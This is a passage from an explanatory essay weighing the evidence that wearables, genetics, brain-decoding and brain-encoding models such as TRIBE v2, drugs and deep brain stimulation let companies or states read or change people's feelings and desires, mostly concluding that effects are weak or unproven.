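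Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *FEEL*, compared 16 kinds of model on 19 public datasets, again testing on new people. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases that a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect model scores 1. For arousal, the best model on each dataset scored between 0.45, in a test of public speaking and mental arithmetic, and 0.99, in mock online job interviews. Models trained on some everyday datasets scored at most 0.49 on other everyday datasets, roughly what guessing gives on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The same kind of model scored up to 0.79 on laboratory data.

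Kunc and colleagues asked 24 people with smartwatches whether they had felt an intense emotion a few minutes earlier, and collected 3,066 answers over four weeks. They had first trained their model on other people's unlabelled pulse recordings. It distinguished running from sitting very well, with an F1 score of 0.90. For emotion, it only had to detect whether the wearer had felt something intense, not identify which emotion it was. Different versions of the model scored between 0.45 and 0.48 on people whose answers they had not been trained on, about the same as random guessing, which scored 0.46. Training on the wearer's own earlier answers produced a score slightly better than guessing, 0.54 compared with 0.49 on the same test.

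El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on onlookers' labels for podcast clips and tested them on other people's unscripted monologues. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. For arousal, the best audio model's ratings had an agreement of 0.48 with onlookers' ratings, but only 0.03 with the speakers' own. For valence, agreement with the speakers' ratings was about 0.3 for most models, but rose as high as 0.8 in passages that a language model had rated as most personally significant to the speaker. In those passages, text-only models did better than the audio model.

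Faces can reveal little even when a warning would be useful. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers filmed people in a driving simulator as their self-driving car, set to a dynamic driving style, met a crossing pedestrian. Emotion recognition software classified 15 of 24 faces as neutral throughout, and the researchers found no visible reaction that it had missed.

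None of these studies compared forecasts of what somebody would buy or vote for with and without bodily data, so they leave open the main question about Harari's formula, which is how much such data adds to a record of clicks. They do show that outsiders can read a little about people's feelings from a wristband, and sometimes rather more from what people say about things that matter to them, which a chatbot receives without any sensor.

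### The bracelet, with invented numbers

Suppose 20 million people wear Harari's bracelet and 1 in 1,000 of them, or 20,000, is angry at the leader. Suppose also that the sensor is right 90% of the time, both for people who are angry and for people who aren't. These numbers are invented, and 90% is generous given the results from daily life.

True alarms: 20,000 × 0.9 = 18,000

False alarms: 19,980,000 × 0.1 = 1,998,000

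Share of alarms that are true: 18,000 / 2,016,000 ≈ 0.9%

The state would have to send more than two million people to the camps to catch 18,000 angry ones, and it would still miss another 2,000. As with the Facebook model that predicted who was gay, most positive results are false because so few people have the trait the system is meant to detect.

The bracelet takes readings all day, and combining them would greatly reduce false alarms if the errors were independent, meaning that one false alarm didn't make another more likely. Suppose the police arrest only people whom the bracelet flags five times out of five. The chance of being flagged every time is 0.9⁵, or 59%, for an angry person and 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, for anyone else. The police would then arrest about 11,800 angry people and only 200 others.

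Independence is a strong assumption, though. Someone who is terrified of the leader, or who adores him, may have a racing heart every time they see his portrait. If just 1% of the wearers who aren't angry react like this every time, the bracelet will keep flagging about 200,000 of them however often it measures. Even if it also caught every angry person, only about one alarm in 11 would be true.

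The state could adjust the bracelet to each wearer, which helped Kunc and colleagues. But their volunteers answered questions about their feelings, presumably honestly, whereas few North Koreans would tell the police that they had felt angry at the leader. The state could instead compare a wearer's reaction to the leader's portrait with his reaction to a stranger's. This would correct for a naturally fast pulse, but it wouldn't distinguish anger from fear.

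A dictator might also not care about the bracelet's errors. Someone it flags is about nine times as likely to be angry as a random citizen, which is enough to decide whose phone to tap. And if people believe that the bracelet works, fear may lead them to avoid anything that could make them angry, including conversations with friends who complain, even if the sensor is inaccurate. But a regime that punished a tenth of its population would lose workers and soldiers it needs, and people may stop trying to look loyal if loyalty doesn't protect them.

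Harari describes a real case in which a security service acted on a false alarm. In October 2017, a Palestinian labourer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook and wrote "Good morning!" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated this as "Hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him, then released him once they realised the mistake. The officers may have thought it safer to arrest an innocent man than to ignore a possible attacker, and the same incentive would apply if software misread a body instead of a text.

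An advertiser can make better use of imprecise emotion reading than the secret police can. It can look for common states such as boredom, where doing modestly better than guessing is useful and a mistake wastes only an advertisement. It can also check whether the customer bought anything, which matters more to it than whether it read her mood correctly.

### Police, employers and railways

Police have already tried emotion recognition. In 2021 the BBC reported the account of an anonymous software engineer who had installed emotion-recognition cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs. He said the software turned small changes in a person's face into a pie chart, with a red segment for a negative or anxious state of mind. He also said the stations had restraint chairs, which are likely to make anyone strapped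 into them anxious, whether or not they are guilty.

The US Transportation Security Administration used human observers for a similar job, training officers to watch airport passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception. By 2013, it had spent about $900 million on this since 2007. That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the programme and found that people who try to spot deception from such signs do no better than chance, or only slightly better.

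Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, sent images of passengers at some stations to Amazon software that estimates age, sex and emotion. *WIRED* reported this in 2024, based on documents obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. According to the documents, the results could be used to measure passengers' satisfaction and to increase income from advertising and shops. A company that worked on the trials said the emotion analysis was dropped while they were under way.

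The best-known case in hiring is HireVue, an American company that sells software for video job interviews. The software used to analyse applicants' faces as well as their answers. In 2021, after criticism from privacy campaigners, HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces. It said that language-analysis software had improved so much that analysing faces no longer added significantly to its predictions. The European Union has since banned most emotion recognition at work.

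These cases are good evidence for the fourth premise, that companies and governments have the motive and the reach. They are much weaker evidence for the second, because organisations have bought emotion recognition without showing that it works.

### Genes

Genes might reveal lasting dispositions where a pulse reveals at most a passing state. Most behaviour that researchers have studied is partly heritable, but through thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects. Geneticists add these up in a polygenic score:

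score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and β is the variant's effect, estimated by comparing very many people.

One of the best genetic scores for anything close to behaviour predicts how long people stay in education. Aysu Okbay and colleagues built it in 2022 from the genomes of about three million people, and it accounts for 12 to 16% of the differences in length of education. Parents with high scores also tend to have more money and more books, so the score partly reflects the child's home rather than the child's own biology. When Okbay and colleagues took the parents' scores into account, the association fell by about half. The share of differences explained depends on the square of the association, so it falls to roughly a quarter of its original size, or 3 to 4%.

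For the same reason, the score is much worse at telling apart two siblings, who share a home, than two strangers. An insurer that only wants a forecast could still use the full association, but could get some of the same information from a postcode or the parents' occupations. Scores for personality traits are weaker still, typically explaining a few per cent of the variation at most. Most scores have been built mainly from people of European descent, and these predict much less well for everyone else.

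However, the essays in the British study of people born in 1958 predicted education about as well as genetic data, or better. A genome would probably add little for a company that already has someone's messages and purchases. It also doesn't change from day to day, so it can't show when the person is angry, lonely or about to buy something.

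## Models that read the brain or predict its response to content

Brain activity changes from second to second, unlike a genome. Researchers use AI to model it in two ways. Decoding models use recorded brain activity to infer what a person is seeing, hearing or trying to say. Encoding models predict the brain activity that content, such as a video, will cause.

A decoder needs a recording of the person it reads, so it only works on people who have an implant, wear a sensor or lie in a scanner. An encoder needs recordings only while researchers are training it. Afterwards, anyone can give it an advertisement and get a predicted brain response before any customer sees the advertisement.

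### Implants that decode speech

The most accurate decoders use electrodes that surgeons place in or on the brain. A paralysed patient tries to say known sentences, and software learns which patterns of activity go with which sounds or words. The software can then decode new sentences.

*UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Over two years of daily use without researchers present, he produced 2 million words with the implant at 56 words a minute, and its accuracy in controlled tests was 99%. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) describes a woman with ALS who received two implants in September 2026, one of them to pick up the tones of Mandarin. After more than a month of training, the system decoded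 about 80 characters a minute with over 95% accuracy when she attempted to speak, and about 110 a minute with over 90% accuracy when she spoke silently. Also in September 2026, the company Paradromics announced that the first person to use its implant for speech had talked with her grandchildren on the phone in her own words.

All these patients wanted the software to decode their brain activity and worked to make that happen. Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* calls the need to collect data from each patient a major barrier to wider use. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* and concluded that communication increasingly depends on calibration, feedback and user control as well as accuracy. An implant company could still misuse the data it records, but only data from people who had agreed to brain surgery.

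### Decoding without surgery

Three methods can record brain activity from outside the head. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity through the scalp. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity with a delay of several seconds.

Yang and colleagues warn that three quite different tasks can all produce text: picking the right words from a list, transcribing the exact words, and recovering the gist. Headlines about mind-reading often don't specify which one the software did.

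*Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (Levy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the brain activity of 35 healthy volunteers while they typed sentences they had just memorised. The model that decoded the sentences from these recordings got 29% of characters wrong with MEG and 65% with EEG. With MEG, the error rate ranged from 18% for the best participant to 47% for the worst. Typing involves finger movements, which probably makes it easier to decode than a private thought.

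How accurately a decoder identifies speech that people hear depends a lot on how much help it gets. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) describes a 2023 system that had to pick the three-second stretch of speech someone was hearing from more than a thousand candidates. With MEG, it was right up to 41% of the time. The benchmark in *MEG2text* (2026) gives the decoder the moment each word began and a list of 50 words to rank. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) also supplies the timing, and reports 22.3% accuracy when the model decodes neighbouring words together and 9.5% when it decodes each word separately.

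Whole sentences are much harder to decode. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) puts the best word error rate at 88%, or 88 corrections for every 100 words. Accuracy improves with more data from the same person. It also improves when the decoder can combine several recordings of the same words, but someone who wanted to spy on a passing thought would have only one recording of it.

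Inner speech is even harder to decode. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* describes an experiment with one participant and a vocabulary of five words. Even for silent reading, accuracy was only 30 to 40%, compared with 20% for guessing. The useful signal came from the visual cortex about 150 milliseconds after the word appeared, so the decoder may have detected what the word looked like rather than what the person was thinking.

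Researchers have had more success decoding the gist of language. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026) describes a 2023 system that used fMRI to reconstruct the meaning of language people heard or imagined. Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin built the system and trained it on about 16 hours of recordings from each participant. When they tested whether it would work without a person's cooperation, a decoder trained on other people did barely better than chance, and participants could disrupt their own decoder by silently listing animals or telling themselves another story. In 2025, Tang and Alexander Huth cut the training for a new person to about an hour by adapting a decoder trained on other people. The need for long training may therefore protect people only temporarily, but they will probably still be able to disrupt decoding by thinking about something else.

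Even a perfect speech decoder would mostly tell a company the kind of thing that many people already type to a chatbot.

### Forecasting hits from a few brains

In neuroforecasting, researchers scan the brains of a small group of people while they consider songs, films or other products, and use their brain activity to forecast which of these will succeed with the public. A record company could use this method to predict which song will sell without knowing what anyone is thinking. The most important region for these forecasts is the nucleus accumbens, a small area deep in the brain that responds to the prospect of a reward.

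Gregory Berns and Sara Moore of Emory University published an early study in 2012. In 2006, they had scanned 27 teenagers who listened to 15-second clips from a pool of 120 songs, mostly by little-known musicians, and rated them. They then counted the songs' sales over the next three years. Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, correlated with sales, but the ratings did not. Using the brain data, they could identify about a third of the songs that went on to sell more than 20,000 copies.

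In a 2017 study by Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 30 people in a scanner decided whether to give money to projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast which projects would reach their funding goals weeks later, while the participants' own decisions did not. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) lists this among several studies in which measured brain activity forecast what a population would do.

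These studies are good evidence that biological data can add to what people report. They support the second premise, that outsiders can predict people better than people predict themselves, but only for groups. Neither study shows that scanning 30 people can reveal whether a particular stranger will buy a song. A forecast of which songs will sell is also not evidence that promoting them would increase their sales.

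### TRIBE v2

Scanning people is slow and expensive, and a brain-encoding model might make it unnecessary. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) announced such a model on 26 March. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets anyone download the model for non-commercial use.

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, explain how it works. TRIBE v2 takes video, sound and text, or whichever of these is available. Three existing AI models, one for each medium, first turn the content into lists of numbers that summarise it. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, combines these numbers over stretches of 100 seconds. A final layer converts the result into a predicted fMRI signal for each second at 20,484 points on the surface of the brain. The researchers also trained the model to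 predict activity in deeper regions, including the nucleus accumbens, but those predictions were two to three times less accurate.

The researchers trained the model to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and brain recordings of people who watched films and the sitcom *Friends* or listened to podcasts. The paper reports using 451.6 hours of recordings from 25 people for training and another 666.1 hours from 695 people for testing. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds* describes the combined set, more than 1,000 hours from 720 people, as training data.

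The model's final layer normally has separate settings for each person in the training data. In a random tenth of cases, the researchers bypassed these and used a shared layer for an "unseen subject". Because this layer had to make predictions for everybody, it learned the typical response. The model can use it to predict that response to a new video without anyone being scanned.

In the dataset with the clearest recordings, from 176 people, the model's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of the median participant's recording. A single recording contains a lot of noise, which partly cancels out in an average, so this doesn't mean the predictions give more information about any participant than a scan of that participant would.

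Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, tested TRIBE v2 with simple patterns and tones. The model placed the response to motion in the correct region. Of the 1% of points that responded most selectively to motion, 22% fell in that region, which makes up only 0.42% of the brain's surface. But in a real brain, something on the left of a person's view mainly activates the right side of the visual cortex, and the model showed no such effect. Strawa expected this, because TRIBE v2 averages its video features across the whole picture. The model is therefore probably a poor tool for deciding where on the screen to put a logo.

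TRIBE v2's developers write that it treats the brain as "a passive observer" and does not model how the brain produces behaviour. They and other researchers also caution, in IBM Think's *The brain in the machine*, that predictions for new content or new people still need experimental testing. Three groups have since tested whether the predicted brain activity helps forecast or influence what people do.

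### Replays on YouTube

Sahu and Pandey used YouTube's "most replayed" graphs, which show the parts of a video that viewers watch again. They took 48 videos, including music, comedy and science, and ran the first minute of each through the public version of TRIBE v2. They then reduced the predicted response to one number per second:

eₜ = √[(P₁ₜ² + P₂ₜ² + … + P_Vₜ²) / V]

Here Pᵥₜ is the predicted signal at point v and second t, and V is the number of points (20,484). A high e means the video drives the brain strongly at that moment, whichever regions are involved.

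People tend to replay the openings of videos whatever they contain, and the predicted response also tends to follow a trend over time, so the two curves could match regardless of content. Sahu and Pandey therefore removed a smooth time trend from both curves before comparing them. The remaining (partial) correlation averaged 0.058 across the videos, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. This is indistinguishable from zero and no better than the result for the soundtrack's loudness (0.040).

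Sahu and Pandey trained a second model to predict replays from the full pattern of brain activity. On videos it hadn't seen, it reached a correlation of 0.47, but so did guessing the average replay curve of the other videos. With a stricter correction for time, the model's predictions matched the right video no better (0.14) than an unrelated one (0.15). A company selling "neural" engagement scores could easily report the 0.47 without meaning to mislead anyone.

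Among the videos in this small study, a stronger predicted response did not go with more views, and the results rule out correlations above about 0.14 for the main measure. The study has two important gaps. The model's surface map leaves out the nucleus accumbens, the region that was most useful in neuroforecasting. All the videos also had at least 80,000 views, so the researchers could not properly test whether the model can distinguish popular videos from unpopular ones.

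### Which clips people remember

*Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior* (Rodrigues, 2026) tested whether the brain responses predicted by TRIBE v2 can be used to predict memorability, the chance that people will recognise a short clip when they see it again. TRIBE v2 computes these responses from the video, so they might predict memorability only because the video features used to compute them do. Rodrigues therefore compared them with the output of V-JEPA 2, the part of TRIBE v2 that processes the picture before the model predicts any brain activity, using each to predict memorability scores from human viewers.

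| Dataset | Predicted brain response | Plain visual features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memento10k (499 clips) | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| VideoMem (820 clips) | 0.415 | 0.368 |

The figures are rank correlations, which would be 1 if the predictions put the clips in exactly the right order. The brain response gave the higher correlation on VideoMem and the lower one on Memento10k. Rodrigues repeated the comparison with ten different divisions of the data, and both results held every time.

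He had planned the study around the hypothesis that the brain response would do better on Memento10k, and he reports that this hypothesis failed. Because he found the reversal only afterwards, it deserves a little more caution, although its consistency makes pure chance unlikely. The information the brain model learned from scans does seem to help sometimes. On Memento10k, adding it to the visual features raised the correlation from 0.594 to 0.609. That gain is small, and an advertiser would have to check whether there was any gain for each kind of video.

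### MemCrafter: a video generator in a loop with a brain model

*From Seeing to Remembering* (Dang, He and colleagues, 2026) used TRIBE v2 to make videos more memorable. Its system, MemCrafter, starts from a written description, such as a red fox leaping through deep snow, and then works as follows.

1. A video generator, LTX-2.5, makes a five-second clip from the description.
2. TRIBE v2 predicts the brain's response to the clip. MemCrafter averages this response over time within each region of the brain's surface, using a standard map with 200 regions.
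3. A formula turns the regional averages into a memorability score.
4. A separate AI reviewer looks at eight frames and judges how well the clip still matches the original description.
5. A language model receives both scores, the contribution of each region and the history of earlier attempts. It also uses general knowledge about the brain. If a region involved in attention matters, for instance, it may try adding sudden movement. It then rewrites the description.
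6. The generator makes a new clip, and the process repeats for 20 rounds. MemCrafter keeps the clip with the highest sum of memorability and match.

The formula in the third step is a weighted sum:

m = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₂₀₀r₂₀₀ + b

Here r is the predicted activity of a region, w is its weight and b is a constant. Dang and colleagues chose the weights by fitting the formula to human memory scores for clips from VideoMem, the dataset on which the brain response also did best in Rodrigues' test. On 297 clips not used in the fitting, the formula's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.637. That is well above Rodrigues' 0.415, probably in part because Dang and colleagues selected a larger share of very memorable and very forgettable clips, which makes ranking easier.

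The final description for the fox was of a close-up in which it leaps suddenly and plunges face-first into the snow, though a film director might have suggested much the same without a brain model.

MemCrafter adjusts the video to a prediction and uses no person's response while it runs. A true closed loop would measure a viewer's response and adjust the content to that. Dang and colleagues mention another system, MindPilot, which does this with images and EEG.

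They first compared MemCrafter with other methods by computer, on 100 descriptions. One column below gives scores from MemCrafter's own brain-based measure, and the other gives scores from an independent memorability predictor that the loop did not use.

| Method | Brain-based score | Independent score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LTX-2.5 alone | 0.759 | 0.847 |
| LTX-2.5 with descriptions rewritten once by a language model | 0.794 | 0.849 |
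| Seedance-2.5, told to make the clip memorable | 0.848 | 0.859 |
| MemCrafter | 0.908 | 0.871 |

MemCrafter improved on LTX-2.5 alone by 0.149 on the score it was optimising, but by only 0.024 on the independent one. The two scales may not be directly comparable. Still, one would expect a gap like this if some of the changes raised the optimised score without making the clips more memorable.

The researchers then tested 30 people, who each watched a stream of short videos and pressed the space bar when they recognised one from earlier. The stream included ten clips from MemCrafter and ten from Seedance-2.5, a rival video generator, and each of these clips reappeared after 45 to 97 other videos. Viewers recognised MemCrafter's clips 85.00% of the time and Seedance's 77.14% of the time, a statistically significant difference.

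This is evidence that the whole system makes memorable clips, but it doesn't show how much the brain model contributed. MemCrafter's clips came from a different generator, used descriptions rewritten by a language model, and were the best of 20 rounds. Any of these could have produced the difference. Dang and colleagues found that removing the information about brain regions lowered memorability, but software, not people, judged those clips, and the reduced versions still used the brain-based score. A better test would run the same loop with the same generator, replace TRIBE v2 with plain visual features, and show both sets of clips to people.

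### Average responses and individual wants

TRIBE v2's focus on the typical viewer also limits what it can do to a particular one. A person's response to a video can be split into two parts:

response of person i = average response + personal difference of person i

Individual differences cancel out when responses are averaged over all viewers. Suppose a video of a spider raises activity in some brain region by 1 in half the viewers and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average response is 0, the same as for a video that affects no one. A model with no information about the viewer minimizes its average squared error by predicting 0. But someone who wants to frighten a particular viewer, or sell them something, needs to know which half that viewer is in.

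Sahu and Pandey think averaging explains their failure to predict replays. They found that the public version of TRIBE v2 has no settings for individuals, so it gives identical predictions for different people. Yet YouTube's replay graphs are also averages over viewers, so losing personal differences can't be the whole explanation. Sahu and Pandey suggest that the model also blurs differences between videos, but their evidence for this is borderline. They also built separate models for four people, and the agreement between the four predicted responses didn't track replays either. The missing reward region, or a weak link between brain activity and replaying, could explain the result just as well.

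Predictions can be tailored to an individual, but this requires scanning that person's brain. d'Ascoli and colleagues improved TRIBE v2's predictions for individuals by training it further on up to an hour of each person's recordings. In *NeuroWorld*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a model that starts from a recording of someone's brain activity and predicts how it will continue as a film plays. For their new dataset, 20 people each spent about seven hours watching videos in a scanner. A platform with a billion users can't scan them all, but it does have records of what they clicked.

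An average may be enough for someone who shows everybody the same thing, such as a political party choosing one television advertisement. This use is closer to an ordinary focus group than to hacking in Harari's sense.

Memorability is also a poor measure of desire. A viewer may remember a revolting advertisement for years and avoid the product because of it. Memorability does help a brand that shoppers would otherwise forget, but viewers in the MemCrafter experiment only had to recognise clips within a single session. The experiment did not measure whether they wanted or bought anything they had seen, so it is no evidence of uplift or of a changed preference.

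An advertiser could replace the memorability score in the loop with one that predicts purchases. It would need purchase records to fit the new formula, but it could also use those records to train a model that predicts purchases directly from the video. TRIBE v2 would be worth including only if it improved on that simpler model's predictions. In Rodrigues' similar comparison for memory, TRIBE v2 did better once and worse once.

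## Changing desires directly with drugs and brain stimulation

Drugs and electrodes can alter brain activity, which TRIBE v2 can only predict. The clearest evidence that they change what people want comes from an unwelcome side effect.

### Drugs that made patients gamble

Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward. Dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, treat the disease by activating the same receptors as dopamine. They also act on the brain's reward pathways, and some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

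Weintraub, Koester and Potenza (2010), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, measured how common this is among 3,090 patients in the DOMINION study. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, a manufacturer supported the study, and the researchers chose patients at random from those with appointments at specialist centres in the US and Canada. Interviewers who didn't know which drugs a patient took then checked for four disorders. MDedge gives the rates from an early presentation of the results:

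| Disorder | Taking a dopamine agonist | Not taking one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| At least one of these | 17% | 7% |

The patients' own doctors had decided who took the drugs, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders* describes better evidence that the drugs cause the disorders, from a study that followed 411 patients. About 45% developed a disorder within five years. The risk rose with the dose and length of treatment, and the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped the drugs. The 45% comes from a single item on a questionnaire, so it probably includes milder cases than the DOMINION interviews did.

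The drugs do not determine which compulsion a patient gets. Suppose a casino secretly gave a dopamine agonist to 1,000 customers, and that the drug causes the whole difference between the columns and affects healthy people as much as patients. The casino would gain 19 compulsive gamblers (3.5% − 1.6% = 1.9%). It would also produce 43 compulsive shoppers, 39 binge eaters and 27 people with compulsive sexual behaviour, some of them the same people. A casino's customers might be unusually prone to gambling. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, the Spanish study, found that affected patients more often had a history of such disorders. Even so, most of the compulsions the drug caused would probably not involve gambling.

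Drugs that weaken a desire are easier to target. Millions of people take semaglutide or similar drugs to reduce their appetite, and many report thinking about food less. Since 1996, California has required some repeat sex offenders against children to take a drug that lowers testosterone, and therefore sexual desire, as a condition of parole. A government can therefore force people it already controls to take drugs that change their desires. But these drugs weaken a whole category of desire, and cannot make someone want a particular restaurant or partner.

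### A sudden taste for Johnny Cash

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered device, usually in the chest, that sends electrical pulses. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a patient, Mr. B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006, surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, the reward region that researchers use in neuroforecasting. Over the next six months his symptoms became mild, and he began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

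Mr. B. had liked the Rolling Stones for decades without caring much about music. About six months after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years he listened to almost nothing else. Whenever the stimulators ran down, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

This reversal is good evidence that the stimulation sustained his new taste, though it comes from a single case with no blinded test. The effect may have been indirect. Mantione and colleagues suggest that he had become more confident and that Cash suited his new self-image. Nobody had planned for him to like Cash in particular, or knows how to produce the same effect with another singer.

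### Pushing people towards or away from risk

Stimulation can also alter choices within seconds. In *Modeling impulsivity and risk aversion in the subthalamic nucleus*, researchers briefly stimulated the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's disease, while 15 patients played a gambling card game. The patients took fewer risks. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version in which a device stimulated for one second after detecting a brain signal linked to risk-taking. Nine patients were more cautious with stimulation than without it.

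The effects are less predictable outside the laboratory. *Emerging Interventions in Behavioral Addictions* describes six Parkinson's patients who stopped gambling compulsively after the operation, but two developed mania that made their gambling worse, and three relapsed for a time while depressed. Fleeting and colleagues report preliminary evidence that stimulating the same brain circuit, one linked to depression, relieved severely depressed patients but caused depression in others who had not been depressed before.

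### How closed-loop stimulation treats depression

A closed-loop brain stimulator measures brain activity and responds to it, whereas most stimulators send pulses continuously. *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes a 36-year-old woman who received this treatment after many drugs and electroconvulsive therapy had failed.

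1. Surgeons temporarily placed ten electrodes in her brain. For ten days, researchers recorded her brain activity and tried stimulating different places while she rated her symptoms.
2. The researchers trained machine-learning models to distinguish recordings from her worse periods from recordings of her better ones. Fast electrical rhythms in the amygdala were enough to do this with 77% accuracy.
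3. Surgeons implanted a permanent device with one lead in the amygdala, to record, and another in an area that includes part of the reward system, to stimulate.
4. Whenever the fast rhythms crossed a set threshold, the device sent six seconds of pulses, too weak for her to feel. The researchers capped this at 300 times a day, or 30 minutes in total.

Her score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 after 12 days and was below 10, which counts as remission, several months later. In BBRF's *Positive Preliminary Results in Highly Personalized Deep-Brain Stimulation Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, she recalls that "my lens of the world changed".

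She was only one patient, and her clinicians sometimes knew which settings were in use. It's also unclear how much the timing mattered. The device detected the signal 468 times a day on average, so it would typically have reached its cap before the evening. Scangos and colleagues did not test whether the same 30 minutes of stimulation at regular intervals would have worked as well.

Newer results are also promising. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) describes DeepAxtiv, a closed-loop system the team unveiled in November 2026. All six patients improved substantially within one to eight weeks, but there was no comparison group. The lack of one matters because two large controlled trials of ordinary deep brain stimulation for depression ended early, after interim analyses found no significant difference between active stimulation and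 the control condition, as *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* explains.

AI mostly helps with calibration. Scangos and colleagues used it to identify which brain signal to monitor, and the implant then only had to compare that signal with a threshold. In *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, researchers used AI to find a brain signal that shows whether a patient is recovering, which could help doctors decide when to adjust the stimulation. DeepAxtiv also adjusts the settings itself.

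### Moods and impulses, but not brands

These treatments changed moods, energy, caution or the strength of an impulse. None of them gave anyone a belief or a favourite brand that somebody else had chosen. UCSF's *Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms* (2021) describes about the most specific effects so far. Stimulating different places in one patient's brain reduced anxiety, raised energy or restored pleasure.

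A manipulator might get round this by timing the stimulation. In 2014, John Arsenault, Wim Vanduffel and colleagues let monkeys choose between two pictures, and stimulated a dopamine-producing region of the brain when a monkey chose the one it had liked less. The monkeys came to prefer that picture. The electrode supplied only the reward, and the researchers tied it to a particular picture by controlling what the monkeys saw. Something similar might work on a person with a well-placed electrode and a screen to watch, but a company that controls the screen can already offer rewards such as money, praise or entertainment without surgery.

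### Oxytocin and trust

A drug that made people trust whoever was talking to them would be much more useful to a manipulator, and for some years scientists seemed to have found one in oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and social attachment. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave it to volunteers as a nasal spray before a trust game. In this game, *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* explains, an investor decides how much money to send to a stranger, the experimenter triples it, and the stranger decides how much to return. Investors who had taken oxytocin sent more. An American company was soon selling an oxytocin spray called Liquid Trust.

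Another experiment seemed to show an even larger effect of oxytocin on trust. Participants wrote down confidential information, put it in an envelope and chose how securely to close it before handing it over. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports two repeats of the experiment by a team that included some of the original researchers. They found no significant effect. Their results rule out a large effect but not a small one.

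By then, six studies had also failed to replicate the 2005 result. The original study's senior author helped plan a large replication, with the analysis fixed in advance. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* quotes the replication's 2020 conclusion that the simple hypothesis of oxytocin increasing trust "can no longer be endorsed". Oxytocin might still affect some people in some situations. But anyone who used the 2005 result in 2010 as proof that biology could make people trusting would have been relying on a prestigious, widely cited finding that didn't hold up. The six-patient depression trial deserves similar caution, although implants act on the brain much more directly than a nasal spray does.

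### Implants and headsets in 2026

The implants that get the most publicity mainly read from the brain. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink has implanted its device in more than 30 people. In November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a later-stage study whose results could support an application to sell the implant. The FDA has not approved the implant itself. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists two active studies, on controlling devices and decoding speech. A third, on restoring vision, would require writing to the brain but hasn't started.

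In 澎湃新闻's *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026), the scientist Hong Bo estimates that about 120 people in China have had a brain-computer implant for more than a month. China's regulator approved the first such product in March 2026, and doctors have prescribed it 12 times. 脑机新声's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026) reports that it reads brain signals to control an air-powered glove that helps people with spinal injuries grip.

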